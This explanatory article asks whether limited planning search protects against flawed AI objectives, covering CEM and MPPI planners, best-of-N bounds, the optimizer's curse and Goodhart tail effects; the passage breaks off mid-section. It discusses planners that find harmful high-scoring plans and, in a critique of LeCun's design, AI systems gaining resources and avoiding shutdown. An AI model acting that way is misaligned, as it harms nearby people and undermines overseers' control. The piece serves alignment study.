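# Planning compute and whether weak search is a lasting safety margin for AI

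## What is a planner's search budget, and why might a small one make an AI system safer?

A planner is the part of an AI system that searches over possible sequences of actions and picks one. Chess programs and some robots have planners. A planner needs a model that predicts what each sequence of actions would lead to, and an objective that turns the prediction into a score. Its search budget is the number of candidate plans it evaluates before it acts. A bigger budget takes more computation, because the system has to simulate every candidate, but it usually finds a plan with a better score.

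Some plans will score well but turn out badly, because objectives leave things out and models make mistakes. A planner that considers few candidates may never find one of these plans. On this view, weak search gives a system a safety margin, which is the gap between its current search strength and the strength at which its flaws become dangerous. How much protection this margin gives depends partly on how planners search.

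### A robot arm and a photograph

*V-JEPA 2* (2025) describes experiments in which a system called V-JEPA 2-AC controls a robot arm on a table, with a two-finger gripper and filmed by one camera. An operator supplies a photograph of how the scene should look, such as the gripper holding a cup, and the system has to work out the movements. The experiments used real Franka Panda arms in two laboratories.

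Its world model predicts what would follow from a sequence of actions. An encoder converts a camera frame into a block of numbers that summarises the scene. A predictor network with about 300 million parameters takes that summary, the arm's current position and a proposed action, and outputs a summary of the next frame. An action is seven numbers: three for the change in the gripper's position, three for its orientation and one for how far it opens. To look several steps ahead, the system feeds each prediction back into the predictor as the next starting point. Researchers call this a latent world model because it predicts compact learned representations instead of pixels. The team trained the predictor on under 62 hours of video of such arms, without labels for the task or for whether the attempt succeeded.

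The planning cost is the number the planner tries to make small. Here it is the distance between the goal photograph and the predicted end of the plan, both in encoded form:

C(a₁, …, a_H) = ‖ẑ_H − z_goal‖

The actions are a₁ to a_H, where H is the rollout horizon, the number of steps ahead that the planner simulates for each candidate plan. ẑ_H is the world model's predicted representation of the last step, and z_goal is the encoded photograph. Nothing else enters the score. A plan that swings the gripper through the spot where someone's hand is resting scores no worse than one that goes around it, if both end in frames that look equally like the photograph.

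The world model also makes errors. When the researchers plotted the predicted cost of a single reaching move, the cost was lowest at about 0.05 along one axis, which was the right direction but half the correct distance of 0.1. Newer systems use the same design with larger components. For example, *RoboJEPA* (2026) also plans towards a goal image, with a predictor of up to 8 billion parameters.

### Three ways to search

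The planner cannot try every plan. Each action is several continuous numbers, and the number of possible sequences grows exponentially with the horizon.

The usual choice for latent world models is the cross-entropy method (CEM), which repeatedly samples plans, keeps the best few and samples again near them. Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, give the procedure with its common setting of 300 candidates, 30 kept and 30 rounds:

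1. Set up a bell curve for every number in the plan, centred on zero with a variance of one.
2. Draw 300 complete action sequences at random from those curves.
3. Run each sequence through the world model and compute its planning cost.
4. Keep the 30 sequences with the lowest cost, known as the elites.
5. Shift each curve so that its centre and spread match those of the elites.
6. Go back to step 2 until 30 rounds are over, then return the centre of the final curves as the plan.

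In the first round the candidates are random movements, and the elites are the ones that happened to go towards the cup. By the last round the curves have usually narrowed and the candidates resemble one another. By then the planner has scored 9,000 plans for one decision. The plan it returns is an average of elites, so it may be one it never scored. Maes and colleagues warn that CEM is not guaranteed to find the best plan overall and becomes harder to apply as the space of actions grows.

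Model predictive path integral control (MPPI) keeps all of its samples and weights them. *Model Predictive Path Integral Control using Covariance Variable Importance Sampling* (2015) sets out the method, and *Information Theoretic Model Predictive Control* (2017) applies it to autonomous driving. The planner adds random noise to a working plan to make many variants, runs each one through the model, and takes a weighted average of them as the new working plan. In the notation of *Exploration as Feedback in Model Predictive Path Integral Control* (2026), a variant with cost J gets a weight proportional to exp(−J/λ), where λ is the temperature setting. If three variants have costs of 1, 2 and 3, their shares of the average at a temperature of 1 are about 67, 24 and 9 percent. At a temperature of 0.1 the lowest-cost variant gets practically all the weight, and at 10 the three count almost equally.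 MPPI needs no derivatives, as *Sampling at Scale* (2026) notes; it only has to run the model forward.

Gradient descent on the action sequence does use derivatives. The world model is a neural network, so a computer can calculate how the cost would change if any one number in the plan changed slightly. The planner starts from a guess, computes those slopes for the whole plan at once, and moves every number a little way downhill:

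a ← a − η · ∂C/∂a

Here η is the step size, and the planner repeats the update until the cost stops falling. The arithmetic is the same as in training a network, except that the planner adjusts the actions and keeps the network's weights fixed. The budget is then the number of updates per starting guess multiplied by the number of starting guesses.

In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, LeCun (2022) gives gradient methods a central place in his design for planning machines, but he allows that they can work badly when a tiny change in an action abruptly changes the outcome. The gradient is a poor guide when, for example, a gripper just catches or just misses the rim of a cup. For such cases he lists alternatives that include tree search and dynamic programming.

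### Acting, looking and planning again

These methods all produce a sequence of actions, but the arm doesn't have to carry out all of them. V-JEPA 2-AC executes only the first action, takes a new camera frame and runs the search again, which control engineers call model-predictive control. Prediction errors accumulate along an imagined sequence, and starting again from a new observation removes them. Replanning doesn't correct an error in the objective, because the next search minimises that same objective.

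Systems vary a good deal in how often they replan and in the budget for each search. *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (2026) includes a setting with 100 candidates and three rounds. *Learning Latent Action World Models In The Wild* (2026) uses 300 candidates and 15 rounds for robot-arm video, and a single round of 120 candidates for a navigation dataset.

| CEM planner | Candidates per round | Rounds | Plans scored per decision | Actions executed before replanning |
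|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maes and colleagues, block-pushing task | 300 | 30 | 9,000 | 25 |
| Maes and colleagues, other tasks | 300 | 10 | 3,000 | 25 |
| *V-JEPA 2*, real robot arm | 800 | 10 | 8,000 | 1 |
| *Learning Latent Action World Models In The Wild*, robot-arm video | 300 | 15 | 4,500 | 1 |
| *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models*, smaller setting | 100 | 3 | 300 | 2 |

Counting plans per decision can be misleading because one decision may cover several actions. A planner that scores 9,000 plans for 25 actions scores 360 per action, while V-JEPA 2-AC scores 8,000 per action, which takes 16 seconds on a single graphics card.

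### The argument that weakness protects

With these parts in place, the safety argument has four steps.

1. The objective is imperfect. The planning cost omits things that people care about, or the world model mispredicts what a plan would do, and so the score is wrong for some plans.
2. Harmful plans that score well therefore exist, but they are rare among the plans that a planner could try.
3. A weak search evaluates few plans, so it seldom finds the rare harmful ones.
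4. The weakness of the search therefore protects people from the flaws in the objective, for as long as the search stays weak.

For the robot arm, *Learning Latent Goal Costs for Visual World-Model Planning with an Expanding Curriculum* (2026) describes a raw cost that averages squared differences over 256 image patches, with 1,280 numbers for each patch. Patches that show the cup get no more weight than patches that show the tabletop. A cost computed this way can only be a proxy objective, a measurable stand-in for what the designers want.

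The argument conflates two kinds of flaw. If the world model is wrong, the planner can choose a plan that reaches the goal in prediction but misses it in reality. A plan can also happen exactly as the model predicted and still not be what people wanted, because the cost function is wrong. The gripper that passes through someone's hand on its way to a perfect grasp is an example of this second flaw.

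Image classifiers are known to give high scores to some bad inputs. Tian, Wen and Li (2026) begin *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* with a mosaic of coloured blocks that they optimised until a classifier labelled it a tabby cat with probability 0.99. They point out that planning is a similar optimisation, except that the planner adjusts actions instead of an image, and does so to lower a predicted cost instead of to raise a classifier's confidence. They explain that some plans have a low predicted cost because they are good, and others only because the model is mistaken about them.

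The argument relies on harmful plans being rare. Suppose that one random plan in a million is both harmful and attractive to the planner. A search that draws 9,000 plans at random has just under a 1 percent chance of including such a plan, while one that draws a million has about a 63 percent chance. But real planners do not search purely at random. After its first round, CEM samples near plans that have already scored well, and gradient descent follows the slope of the cost. If the cost falls steadily towards a harmful plan, either method can reach it far sooner than its rarity suggests, though both may miss a harmful plan surrounded by plans that score poorly.

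Opponents of this view accept most of it but deny that the protection will last. The search budget is a setting that can be changed without altering the world model or the goal. For one comparison, *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* multiplies the numbers of candidates and elites by ten and leaves both unchanged. Operators also have a lasting reason to raise the budget, because a search too weak to find rare harmful plans will also miss rare good ones. As computing gets cheaper, the same system with the same flaws will search harder, and the safety margin will shrink even if no one decides to give it up. A safety test at the old budget would be weak evidence about behaviour at the new one. How long the protection lasts depends on how rare the harmful plans are and how fast budgets grow.

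### LeCun's guardrails and their critics

LeCun's 2022 proposal for safe planning machines relies on hard-wired drives rather than weak search. The system perceives the state of the world, proposes a sequence of actions, simulates the result, scores it, improves the sequence and then acts. The score combines a trainable critic's estimate of costs further in the future with a hard-wired "intrinsic cost", where the designers put the system's basic drives. LeCun's examples for a robot include "pain" from excessive force, "hunger" when energy runs low, and discomfort at the pain of nearby humans. He writes that the intrinsic cost must be immutable to prevent an uncontrolled drift towards bad behaviour.

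*Objective-Driven AI*, LeCun's (2024) slides for a Harvard lecture, calls the safety terms guardrail objectives and defines them as "immutable objective terms that ensure safety". The planner minimises them together with a task objective, which measures the distance to the goal. The slides place the task cost at the end of the plan and apply guardrail costs to every predicted state along the way. For the arm, a guardrail might add a large cost to any predicted state with the gripper close to a hand. The plan that sweeps through the hand would then score worse than the plan that goes round it, although both end in the same picture. Crest Africa quotes LeCun offering "don't run people over" as an example of such a rule and comparing hard-wired objectives to animal instincts.

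If the guardrails are right and the world model is accurate, a stronger search should make this scheme work better, because it finds plans that satisfy both kinds of objective more fully. LeCun wants more search in AI generally. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), a published conversation that covers what language models lack, he calls finding answers to new problems by search "absolutely crucial". He also says that most interesting search problems are intractable, but he raises this as a difficulty for the field and claims no safety benefit from it.

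The working planners have so far implemented only half of the design. Huang (2026), in *VJEPA*, describes LeCun's 2022 proposal as a blueprint without a concrete training objective, and traces how later groups turned it into systems that plan. The cost functions that *V-JEPA 2* and *LeWorldModel* use for planning include the distance to the goal but no guardrail term. V-JEPA 2-AC does cap each movement at roughly 13 centimetres, but the stated reason is that large actions were unlike most of the model's training data.

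Steve Byrnes, who works full time on how to specify the motivations of such systems, makes the most detailed criticism in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*. He argues that nobody knows how to write an intrinsic cost that would make a highly capable AI controllable or kind, and that LeCun's paper offers only a few phrases on the matter. Some of the suggested drives look harmful in themselves. For example, a system that minimises "hunger" has a reason to secure its own power supply in case people decline to recharge it. Removing hunger from the list would not help much, because almost any goal, including a useful one such as designing a better solar cell, creates a similar incentive to gain resources and avoid shutdown. Alignment writers call this pattern instrumental convergence.

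Byrnes then tries to build cost terms that would make the system kind. He imagines engineers training a network on video frames that people have labelled for joy, praise and pain, then freezing it and installing it in the intrinsic cost. The network might give a very good score to a situation in which a machine had strapped people to beds and kept them on heroin. Both the frozen network and the critic have to evaluate situations far from their training examples. The system's search makes this worse, because a planner that looks for low cost across a very wide range of possible actions will find whatever anomalies the network contains. Byrnes thinks the problem can be solved in principle, since human brains have some mechanism that produces kindness, but he considers it important enough to halt the rest of the research programme until someone solves it.

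In LeCun's design, the intrinsic cost takes its input from the perception module or the world model, so it would judge an interpreted state of the world and might be harder to fool with an oddly textured video. But those representations are learned, and if they keep changing while the cost stays frozen, the cost may stop measuring what its designers intended.

Another view in alignment discussions is that planning errors are less worrying than this debate suggests. It distinguishes an imperfect world model, a planner short of compute and an imperfect objective. The first two are inevitable, but they do not particularly favour harmful goals. An arm that plans badly towards the cup will fumble rather than competently pursue another goal. A related argument is that a plan has to work in reality to have much effect there, so a deep search through a faulty model may only find plans that fail.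 Neither argument covers the case in which the model is accurate, the search is strong and the objective is wrong.

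## How does a larger search budget change which plan is chosen?

The simplest way to search is to draw N plans at random, score each one and keep the best. Researchers call this best-of-N sampling and use it widely with language models, where the candidates are draft answers and a second network scores them. Most robot planners use more elaborate methods, but with best-of-N a few lines of algebra can show the effect of selection. Below, a plan's score is its planning cost with the sign reversed, so higher is better.

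### The best of N random plans

Suppose the scores of random plans follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The best of 10 plans then scores 1.54 on average. A formula in *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*, a web page of statistical routines, gives about 2.51 for the best of 100. *Sharp Fixed n Bounds and Asymptotic Expansions* (DasGupta, Lahiri and Stoyanov, 2014) gives 3.85 for 10,000 plans, 4.86 for a million and 5.71 for a hundred million. Going from 100 plans to 10,000 therefore adds 1.34 to the average best score, while the next hundredfold increase adds 1.01 and the one after that adds 0.85.

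A common approximation for these averages is √(2 ln N). Nobel (2023), in *Gaussian Extreme Values*, shows that it is an upper limit even if the scores depend on one another, provided each follows the same bell curve. It is a poor estimate, giving 4.29 for 10,000 plans, and DasGupta and colleagues urge people to stop using it unless N is enormous. But because this limit grows very slowly with N, it does show that the gains from a larger search come slowly. Real plan scores may not follow a bell curve, and the gains would then differ.

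Selection can also be measured in bits. In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky (2008) takes the base-two logarithm of one over the chance that a random choice would do at least as well as the outcome achieved. *How to measure optimisation power* gives 19.9 bits for a one-in-a-million solution. The best of N random plans is typically about a one-in-N plan, so best-of-N supplies roughly log₂ N bits, and each doubling of the budget adds one. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay objected that the measure leaves out the number of trials. This hardly matters for best-of-N, where the number of trials determines the number of bits, but other kinds of search can get many more bits from the same number of trials.

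A third measure compares the plans that best-of-N returns with plans drawn at random. Selection makes some plans more likely than they were and others less. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence takes the logarithm of the factor by which each returned plan's probability changed, and averages it over the returned plans. For best-of-N it is

D = ln N − (N − 1)/N

The formula follows from ranking all random plans on a scale u from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). The winner ranks below u only if all N draws do, which has probability uᴺ. Selection therefore multiplies the density of plans at rank u by N·uᴺ⁻¹. The logarithm of that factor is ln N + (N − 1) ln u. Among winners, ln u averages −1/N, so the logarithm averages ln N − (N − 1)/N.

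Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that this formula, which many papers had treated as exact for language models, is only an upper limit on the true divergence. If a model has only two possible answers, both equally likely, the true divergence never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69, while the formula keeps growing with N. The formula is nearly exact when every outcome is rare. It holds for a robot's plans because each plan is a list of continuous numbers and practically never comes up twice.

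### A limit on the harm

Best-of-N does give some support to the idea that weak search protects people. Take any plan that a single random draw produces with probability p. Best-of-N can return that plan only if it is among the N draws. Adding up the chances for each draw gives at most N × p, so

P(best-of-N returns the plan) ≤ N × P(a random draw is the plan)

The same reasoning applies to any set of plans, such as all the harmful ones. It also applies to expected harm, which is the sum of each plan's harm multiplied by its probability. No plan's probability grows more than N-fold, so the sum can't either, as long as harm is never counted as negative. The proof doesn't depend on how plans are scored, so the limit holds even for an objective designed to favour harmful plans.

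An exact formula in Beirami and colleagues also gives this limit. The probability that a given output is chosen as the best of N samples is Fᴺ − (F⁻)ᴺ, where F is the chance that a random output scores no higher than this one and F⁻ is the chance that it scores strictly lower. F − F⁻ is the output's original probability, and the difference between the Nth powers of two numbers from 0 to 1 is at most N times the difference between the numbers. Choosing the best of N samples therefore multiplies an output's probability by at most N.

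The table applies the limit to the earlier example, in which one random plan in a million is harmful. Its last column assumes the worst case, in which every harmful plan outscores every harmless one.

| Plans drawn | Average best score | Bits | KL divergence | Limit on the chance of a harmful plan | Chance in the worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.5 | 6.6 | 3.6 | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| 9,000 | 3.8 | 13.1 | 8.1 | 0.9% | 0.9% |
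| 1,000,000 | 4.9 | 19.9 | 12.8 | 100% | 63% |

A larger search budget makes choosing a harmful plan more likely only to the extent that harmful plans outscore good ones. If a plan's harmfulness is unrelated to its score, the chance of choosing a harmful plan stays at one in a million whatever the budget. If harmful plans tend to score badly, a larger budget lowers that chance.

The guarantee is weaker in practice because it applies to one decision at a time, and a robot makes many. At 9,000 plans per decision, the chance of at least one harmful plan over 100 independent decisions could be as high as 59 percent. Engineers also have to know the baseline rate. To be about 95 percent confident that it is below one in a million, they would have to examine some three million random plans and find no harmful ones.

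The inequality also limits the scoring errors on the chosen plans. If the squared error averages ε² over random plans, it averages at most N × ε² over the plans that best-of-N returns, so the typical error can grow by a factor of √N. A scoring model with a typical error of 0.01 on random plans could have a typical error of 1 on the winners of 10,000-plan searches. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) prove that best-of-N for language models can get worse once N passes a threshold if the scoring model is imperfect. They also prove that any method of choosing among sampled answers has some loss in the worst case, however much computation it uses. That loss depends on the scoring model's error and on how often the language model produces good answers.

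### Why repeated refinement escapes the limit

The proof needs every candidate to come from the original random distribution. CEM meets this condition only in its first round.

Suppose, as an idealisation, that each round could draw its plans from exactly the top tenth, by score, of the previous round's distribution. Each round would make the surviving plans 10 times as likely to be drawn, so after 30 rounds they would be 10³⁰ times as likely as under random sampling (about 100 bits). With 300 candidates a round, this takes 9,000 evaluations. Best-of-9,000 uses the same number but can make a plan at most 9,000 times as likely (about 13 bits). If the harmful plans were the top-scoring millionth of all plans, then after six rounds, or 1,800 evaluations, every plan drawn would be harmful.

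Real CEM differs from this illustration because it can't sample from exactly the top tenth of plans. It fits bell curves to its 30 elites, and those curves include many plans from outside the top tenth and miss isolated plans inside it. Once the curves have narrowed around other plans, an isolated harmful plan is less likely to be sampled than it was at the start. So CEM can make some plans enormously more likely while practically ruling out others that score just as well.

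The factors can still be huge. A plan of five actions with seven numbers each has 35 numbers. If all 35 curves narrow to a fifth of their original width, the density of plans at the centre of the final curves is at least 5³⁵, or about 3 × 10²⁴, times what it was there at the start. The effect on safety depends on where that centre ends up.

The same compounding happens in language models, though more mildly. In blockwise best-of-N, the system writes an answer in pieces and picks the best of N candidates for each piece. Beirami and colleagues note that this generally gives a similar trade-off between reward and divergence with an N about ten times smaller than choosing among full answers. Choosing the best of four candidates at each of ten steps can make a particular answer up to 4¹⁰ (about a million) times as likely, while generating only as much text as four full answers.

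The proof also fails for CEM and MPPI, because both can return an average of plans instead of one they sampled. If one good plan moves the gripper to the left of a bottle and another moves it to the right, their average may go straight into the bottle. Gradient descent randomly samples at most its starting guess, then moves to plans that random sampling might never produce. For all these planners, a small number of evaluations does not by itself limit the harm.

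### The optimizer's curse

Choosing the plan with the highest score also makes that score less reliable. In *The Optimizer's Curse*, Smith and Winkler (2006) consider an analyst who estimates the value of several options and recommends the one with the highest estimate. Each estimate is unbiased, meaning that the errors average to zero for any option picked in advance. The recommended option will still be worth less than its estimate on average, because overestimated options are more likely to rank first.

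In the simplest example in "The Optimizer's Curse", three options are all worth 0, and each estimate has a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so an analyst who picks that option expects 0.85 on average and gets 0. With ten options, the average gap between the winning estimate and the option's true value rises to 1.54. This matches the average score of the best of ten random plans because the whole winning score here is error.

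*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a short proof of this. Call the option with the highest estimate A and the option with the highest true value B. A's estimate is at least as high as B's, and A's true value is at most B's, so A's overestimate is at least as large as B's. B is the same option whatever the estimates turn out to be, so its overestimate averages zero, and A's must average zero or more.

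The disappointment shrinks when the options differ in true value, though more slowly than the original paper reported. Smith and Winkler's (2007) *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* fixes a mistake in the original simulation. For options worth −1, 0 and 1, the analyst picks the best one 73 percent of the time and is disappointed by 0.54 on average, rather than the 0.22 first reported. Errors that all the options share do less damage. If a world model overestimates the grip of the rubber fingers and this raises every plan's score equally, the ranking of the plans stays the same.

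The curse makes the winning estimate too high on average, but choosing the option with the highest estimate can still be the best decision. Suppose each score is the plan's true value plus an independent error, and both follow bell curves centered on zero with standard deviation 1. On average, half of any score above zero is true value and half is error. The highest-scoring of 100 plans has an average score of 3.55 and an average true value of 1.77. With 10,000 plans, those averages rise to 5.44 and 2.72. The overestimate grows, but so does the true value, and a planner like this never does worse on average by searching longer.

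Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior expectation, which here means halving every score. This corrects the forecast but doesn't change the decision, because the plan with the highest score also has the highest half-score. The remedy changes the choice only if some scores are less reliable than others. Suppose true values have a variance of 1, a familiar plan scores 3 with an error variance of 0.25, and a strange plan scores 4 with an error variance of 3. The corrected values are then 2.4 and 1, so the familiar plan is chosen. Ben-Haim asks where anyone would get the probability distributions that the correction needs. This is a serious objection for a learned world model, because engineers know least about its errors on strange plans.

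### Light and heavy tails

Errors that follow a bell curve cause unusually little trouble, because extreme values are so rare. Fewer than 1 percent of values at least 4 standard deviations above the mean are also above 5. If the chance of an error exceeding x is instead 1/x², 64 percent of the errors above 4 are also above 5. Statisticians call a distribution heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding x eventually falls more slowly than any exponential curve, and light-tailed otherwise.

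If a plan's merit and the error in its score both follow bell curves, a very high score usually reflects some real merit and some favorable error, because two fairly large contributions are much more likely than one gigantic one. If the error is heavy-tailed, the most likely explanation is a single gigantic error on an ordinary plan.

For example, suppose true values follow a standard normal distribution and the world model scores 9,999 in 10,000 plans exactly right. It adds an error of at least 20 to the score of each remaining plan, and the chance that this error exceeds x is (20/x)². The table gives the average true value of the plan that best-of-N returns.

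| Plans drawn | Scores always exact | Bell-curve error on every plan | Huge error on one plan in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.77 | 2.48 |
| 500 | 3.04 | 2.15 | 2.89 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 2.72 | about 1.4 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 3.44 | about 0 |

At 100 or 500 plans, the model with rare huge errors gives better results than the one with ordinary noise, so anyone comparing them at those budgets would prefer it. At 10,000 plans, there is a 63 percent chance that at least one plan has a huge error, in which case the search chooses such a plan. At a million plans, the search always chooses a plan with a huge error and achieves nothing.

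Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove both patterns in general in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, named after Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They model optimization as keeping only the plans whose score exceeds a threshold, and then raise the threshold without limit. Both results assume that the error is independent of true value. If the error has a sufficiently heavier tail than true value, the average true value of the surviving plans returns to that of a random plan. If the error's tail falls off faster than any exponential and true value has no upper limit, this average grows without limit.

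They also show that heavy tails undermine a common safeguard in language-model training, a penalty on KL divergence from the original model. When scores are heavy-tailed, a model can reach an arbitrarily high average score while keeping the divergence as close to zero as one likes, by very occasionally producing outputs with extremely high scores. The divergence is an average, so it can stay small even when a few outputs become vastly more likely. The N-times limit is stricter because it applies to each plan separately.

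How selective a planner can safely be depends greatly on the tail of the errors in its score. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) derives rough rules from the correlation between score and true value across all options. With a correlation of 0.99 and bell-curve errors, a planner can select down to about the top one in 50 billion before the score loses its value as a guide. With heavy-tailed errors, the same correlation may not justify going beyond the top 14 percent, and selecting the top 1 percent, roughly what best-of-100 does, would require a correlation of 0.99995. High average accuracy is therefore poor evidence that a planner can safely search harder. However, *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) finds that optimization remains useful when the true goal has a heavier tail than the errors.

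There is little evidence on whether errors in real systems are light-tailed or heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues tested networks that score language-model answers. On 16,000 answers written by a chat model, one network's scores looked close to a bell curve. A search for high-scoring strings of text found nothing extreme enough to produce the catastrophic pattern. They treat this as a sign of light-tailed errors but cannot rule out rarer extreme ones, because there are more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible strings. A robot's planner scores plans by their predicted distance from the target, which cannot fall below zero, and this helps by limiting how much an error can improve a plan's score. Even with that limit, a plan wrongly predicted to reach the target exactly still beats an accurately predicted plan that ends slightly off target, so true results can get worse as the search budget grows.

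The assumption of independence is probably a bigger weakness than the choice of tail. If errors are independent of true value, the worst outcome of endless selection is a plan no better than a random one. Kwa and colleagues say that independence seems not to hold in practice, and they suspect that dependence explains why other researchers have seen true quality fall in networks whose scores look light-tailed. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, find that dependence does not change the nature of the effect when true value and error are both light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues, however, describe a case with light-tailed errors in which only mediocre plans have any error. The top scores then go mostly to mediocre plans, and true value stops growing.

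El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a much worse case. The errors average zero and have the same variance at every level of true value, but their distribution has a heavier tail for worse options. As selection gets stricter, the average true value of the chosen options falls without limit. Something similar could plausibly happen with a robot arm. A violent movement is more likely to break something, and because it is unlike most of the training video, the world model's prediction for it is also more likely to be badly wrong.

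## How reliably does more search make a board-game program stronger?

Board games are the easiest place to measure how much extra search helps, because the rules determine what each move leads to, every finished game has a result, and researchers can run thousands of games in which only the search budget changes. More search makes programs stronger over a wide range of budgets, but in most games the gains shrink as the budget grows, and in some they stop.

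### How a game program searches

A chess player usually has around 30 legal moves, and the opponent has about as many replies to each, so a program cannot follow every line of play. Most of the programs below use Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which grows a tree of moves and spends most effort on the promising branches. The tree begins as a single position, the one on the board. Each simulation then usually adds one position, in four steps:

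1. Selection: start at the current position and keep choosing the most promising move, by a formula given below, until the path leaves the tree.
2. Expansion: add the new position to the tree.
3. Evaluation: estimate who is winning there. Older programs play random moves to the end of the game, which is called a playout. Newer ones use a neural network. If the game is already over, the program uses the actual result.
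4. Backup: pass the estimate back along the path, updating the visit count and average value of every position on it. The sign flips at each level, because what is good for one player is bad for the other.

When the budget runs out, the program usually plays the move with the most visits. Papers count the budget in simulations, visits, playouts, searches or nodes, which all mean nearly the same thing.

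The selection formula balances moves that look good against moves that the search has barely examined. Braun (2026), in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, gives a common version:

score = Q + c · P · √N / (1 + n)

Q is the average value found for the move so far, P is the probability the network assigned to the move before any search, N is the number of visits to the position, n is the number of visits to the move, and c is a constant, here 1.5. Suppose a position has had 100 visits. Move A has a probability of 0.6, 80 visits and an average value of 0.10, so it scores 0.21. Move B has a probability of 0.1, 5 visits and an average value of 0.05, so it scores 0.30. The next simulation therefore examines B, although A has the higher average value and probability. If B turns out badly, its average value and bonus both fall, and the search goes back to A.

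In Braun's example, the network's initial top choice is a move that wins a pawn. The search then finds a dangerous reply, lowers its estimate of that move and visits a safer one more often.

AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that most of these studies imitate, uses search in training as well as in play. It plays games against itself and trains its network to predict both the result of each game and the moves that the search visited most. The network gradually becomes an amortized planner, meaning it outputs in one pass the kind of plan a search would have found. Improving the network also improves the searches that follow.

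### What a rating point is worth

The Elo system gives each player a number, and the difference between two numbers predicts how often each player wins. With a draw counting as half a win, player A's expected score against player B is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((r_B − r_A)/400))

where r_A and r_B are the two ratings. A lead of 100 points gives an expected score of 64 percent, 200 points gives 76 percent and 400 points gives 91 percent. In terms of odds the rule is simpler: every 400 points multiply the odds of winning by ten.

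Studies of search often plot Elo against the logarithm of compute and find a straight line. Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, point out what such a line implies. If each tenfold increase in compute adds k points, then

odds that A beats B = (C_A / C_B)^(k/400)

where C_A and C_B are the two players' compute. This is a power law, so multiplying compute by a fixed factor always multiplies the odds by a fixed factor. With k at 400, a player with three times the compute has odds of three to one. With k at 200, the odds are only the square root of three to one.

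Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, compare the same rule to a lottery in which each player holds a number of tickets equal to their strength and one random draw picks the winner. A player can gain tickets without limit but can never win more than 100 percent of games. Any cheap smartphone can now beat the world chess champion, so further improving a chess program makes almost no difference to a human opponent. The paper applies this to dangerous abilities too. For some of them, most of the harm may come from crossing a fixed threshold, and how far a system goes beyond it would then matter little.

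### Hex and the two-thirds rule

Jones (2021) made the most systematic measurements, using the game Hex, in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*. In Hex, two players take turns placing tokens on a rhombus-shaped board, and the first to connect their own two sides wins. Jones chose the game partly because its difficulty is easy to adjust by changing the board size.

Jones trained about 200 AlphaZero models on boards from 3×3 to 9×9, with networks ranging from one layer of a single neuron to eight layers of 1,024 neurons. Jones saved 2,800 snapshots during training and rated them by playing them against one another, with 1,024 matches for each pair. Another program, MoHex, can play perfectly on boards up to 9×9, so Jones set perfect play at zero Elo and gave weaker players negative ratings.

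For each board, Jones recorded the best rating that any model reached at each level of training compute. On every board, the curve stayed flat at the level of random play, then climbed by about 500 Elo for each tenfold increase in training compute, then went flat again at perfect play. Each step up in board size multiplied the compute needed for perfect play by about seven. The climb was smooth, without the sudden jumps that a key insight might have produced.

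Jones summarises the slope as a rule that a player with twice the opponent's compute wins about two-thirds of games. The fitted slope of 500 gives a win rate of 70 percent, and a slope of 400 would give exactly two-thirds.

A simple model reproduces the two-thirds figure. Each player draws as many random numbers as they have units of compute, and the player with the highest number wins. If one player draws 200 numbers and the other 100, each of the 300 is equally likely to be the highest, so the first player wins two-thirds of the time. Jones, who credits the model to Paul Christiano, suggests that Hex might work the same way, with each player having a pool of strategies proportional to their compute. He adds that, on this evidence, the match may be a coincidence.

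The random-number model is best-of-N sampling with a perfectly accurate score. If scores follow a bell curve, going from 100 draws to 10,000 raises the average best score only modestly, yet the player with 10,000 draws wins 99 percent of the time against the player with 100. A small gain in score can therefore decide almost every contest.

The two-thirds rule does not hold for every game. Neumann and Gros trained AlphaZero agents on Connect Four and on Pentago, in which players rotate a quarter of the board after placing each piece and try to line up five. Elo again rose linearly with the logarithm of training compute, but by only about 220 points per tenfold increase. At that rate, a player with twice the compute wins about 59 percent of the time. The slopes for the two games were almost identical, although a Pentago player can have 288 possible moves and a Connect Four player at most seven.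 Neumann and Gros do not know why the line for Hex was much steeper, but they suggest that the cause may be the type of game, or that it may be a difference in method, since Jones made networks deeper as well as wider while they kept the depth constant. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) also reports partial or complete power laws in Oware and checkers.

All of these slopes are for training compute. To measure the effect of test-time compute, the computation spent on one decision after training, Jones took trained snapshots for the 9×9 board and varied the search from 1 to 512 nodes. Each snapshot's rating followed an S-curve, rising slowly at first, then steeply, then levelling off towards perfect play. Ten times as much training could replace about 15 times as much search at the same strength, which implies roughly 425 Elo per tenfold increase in search on the steep part of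 the curve.

### Search curves in Go and chess

Programs can play Hex perfectly on a small board. Go and chess are much harder, and nobody knows what perfect play in them looks like.

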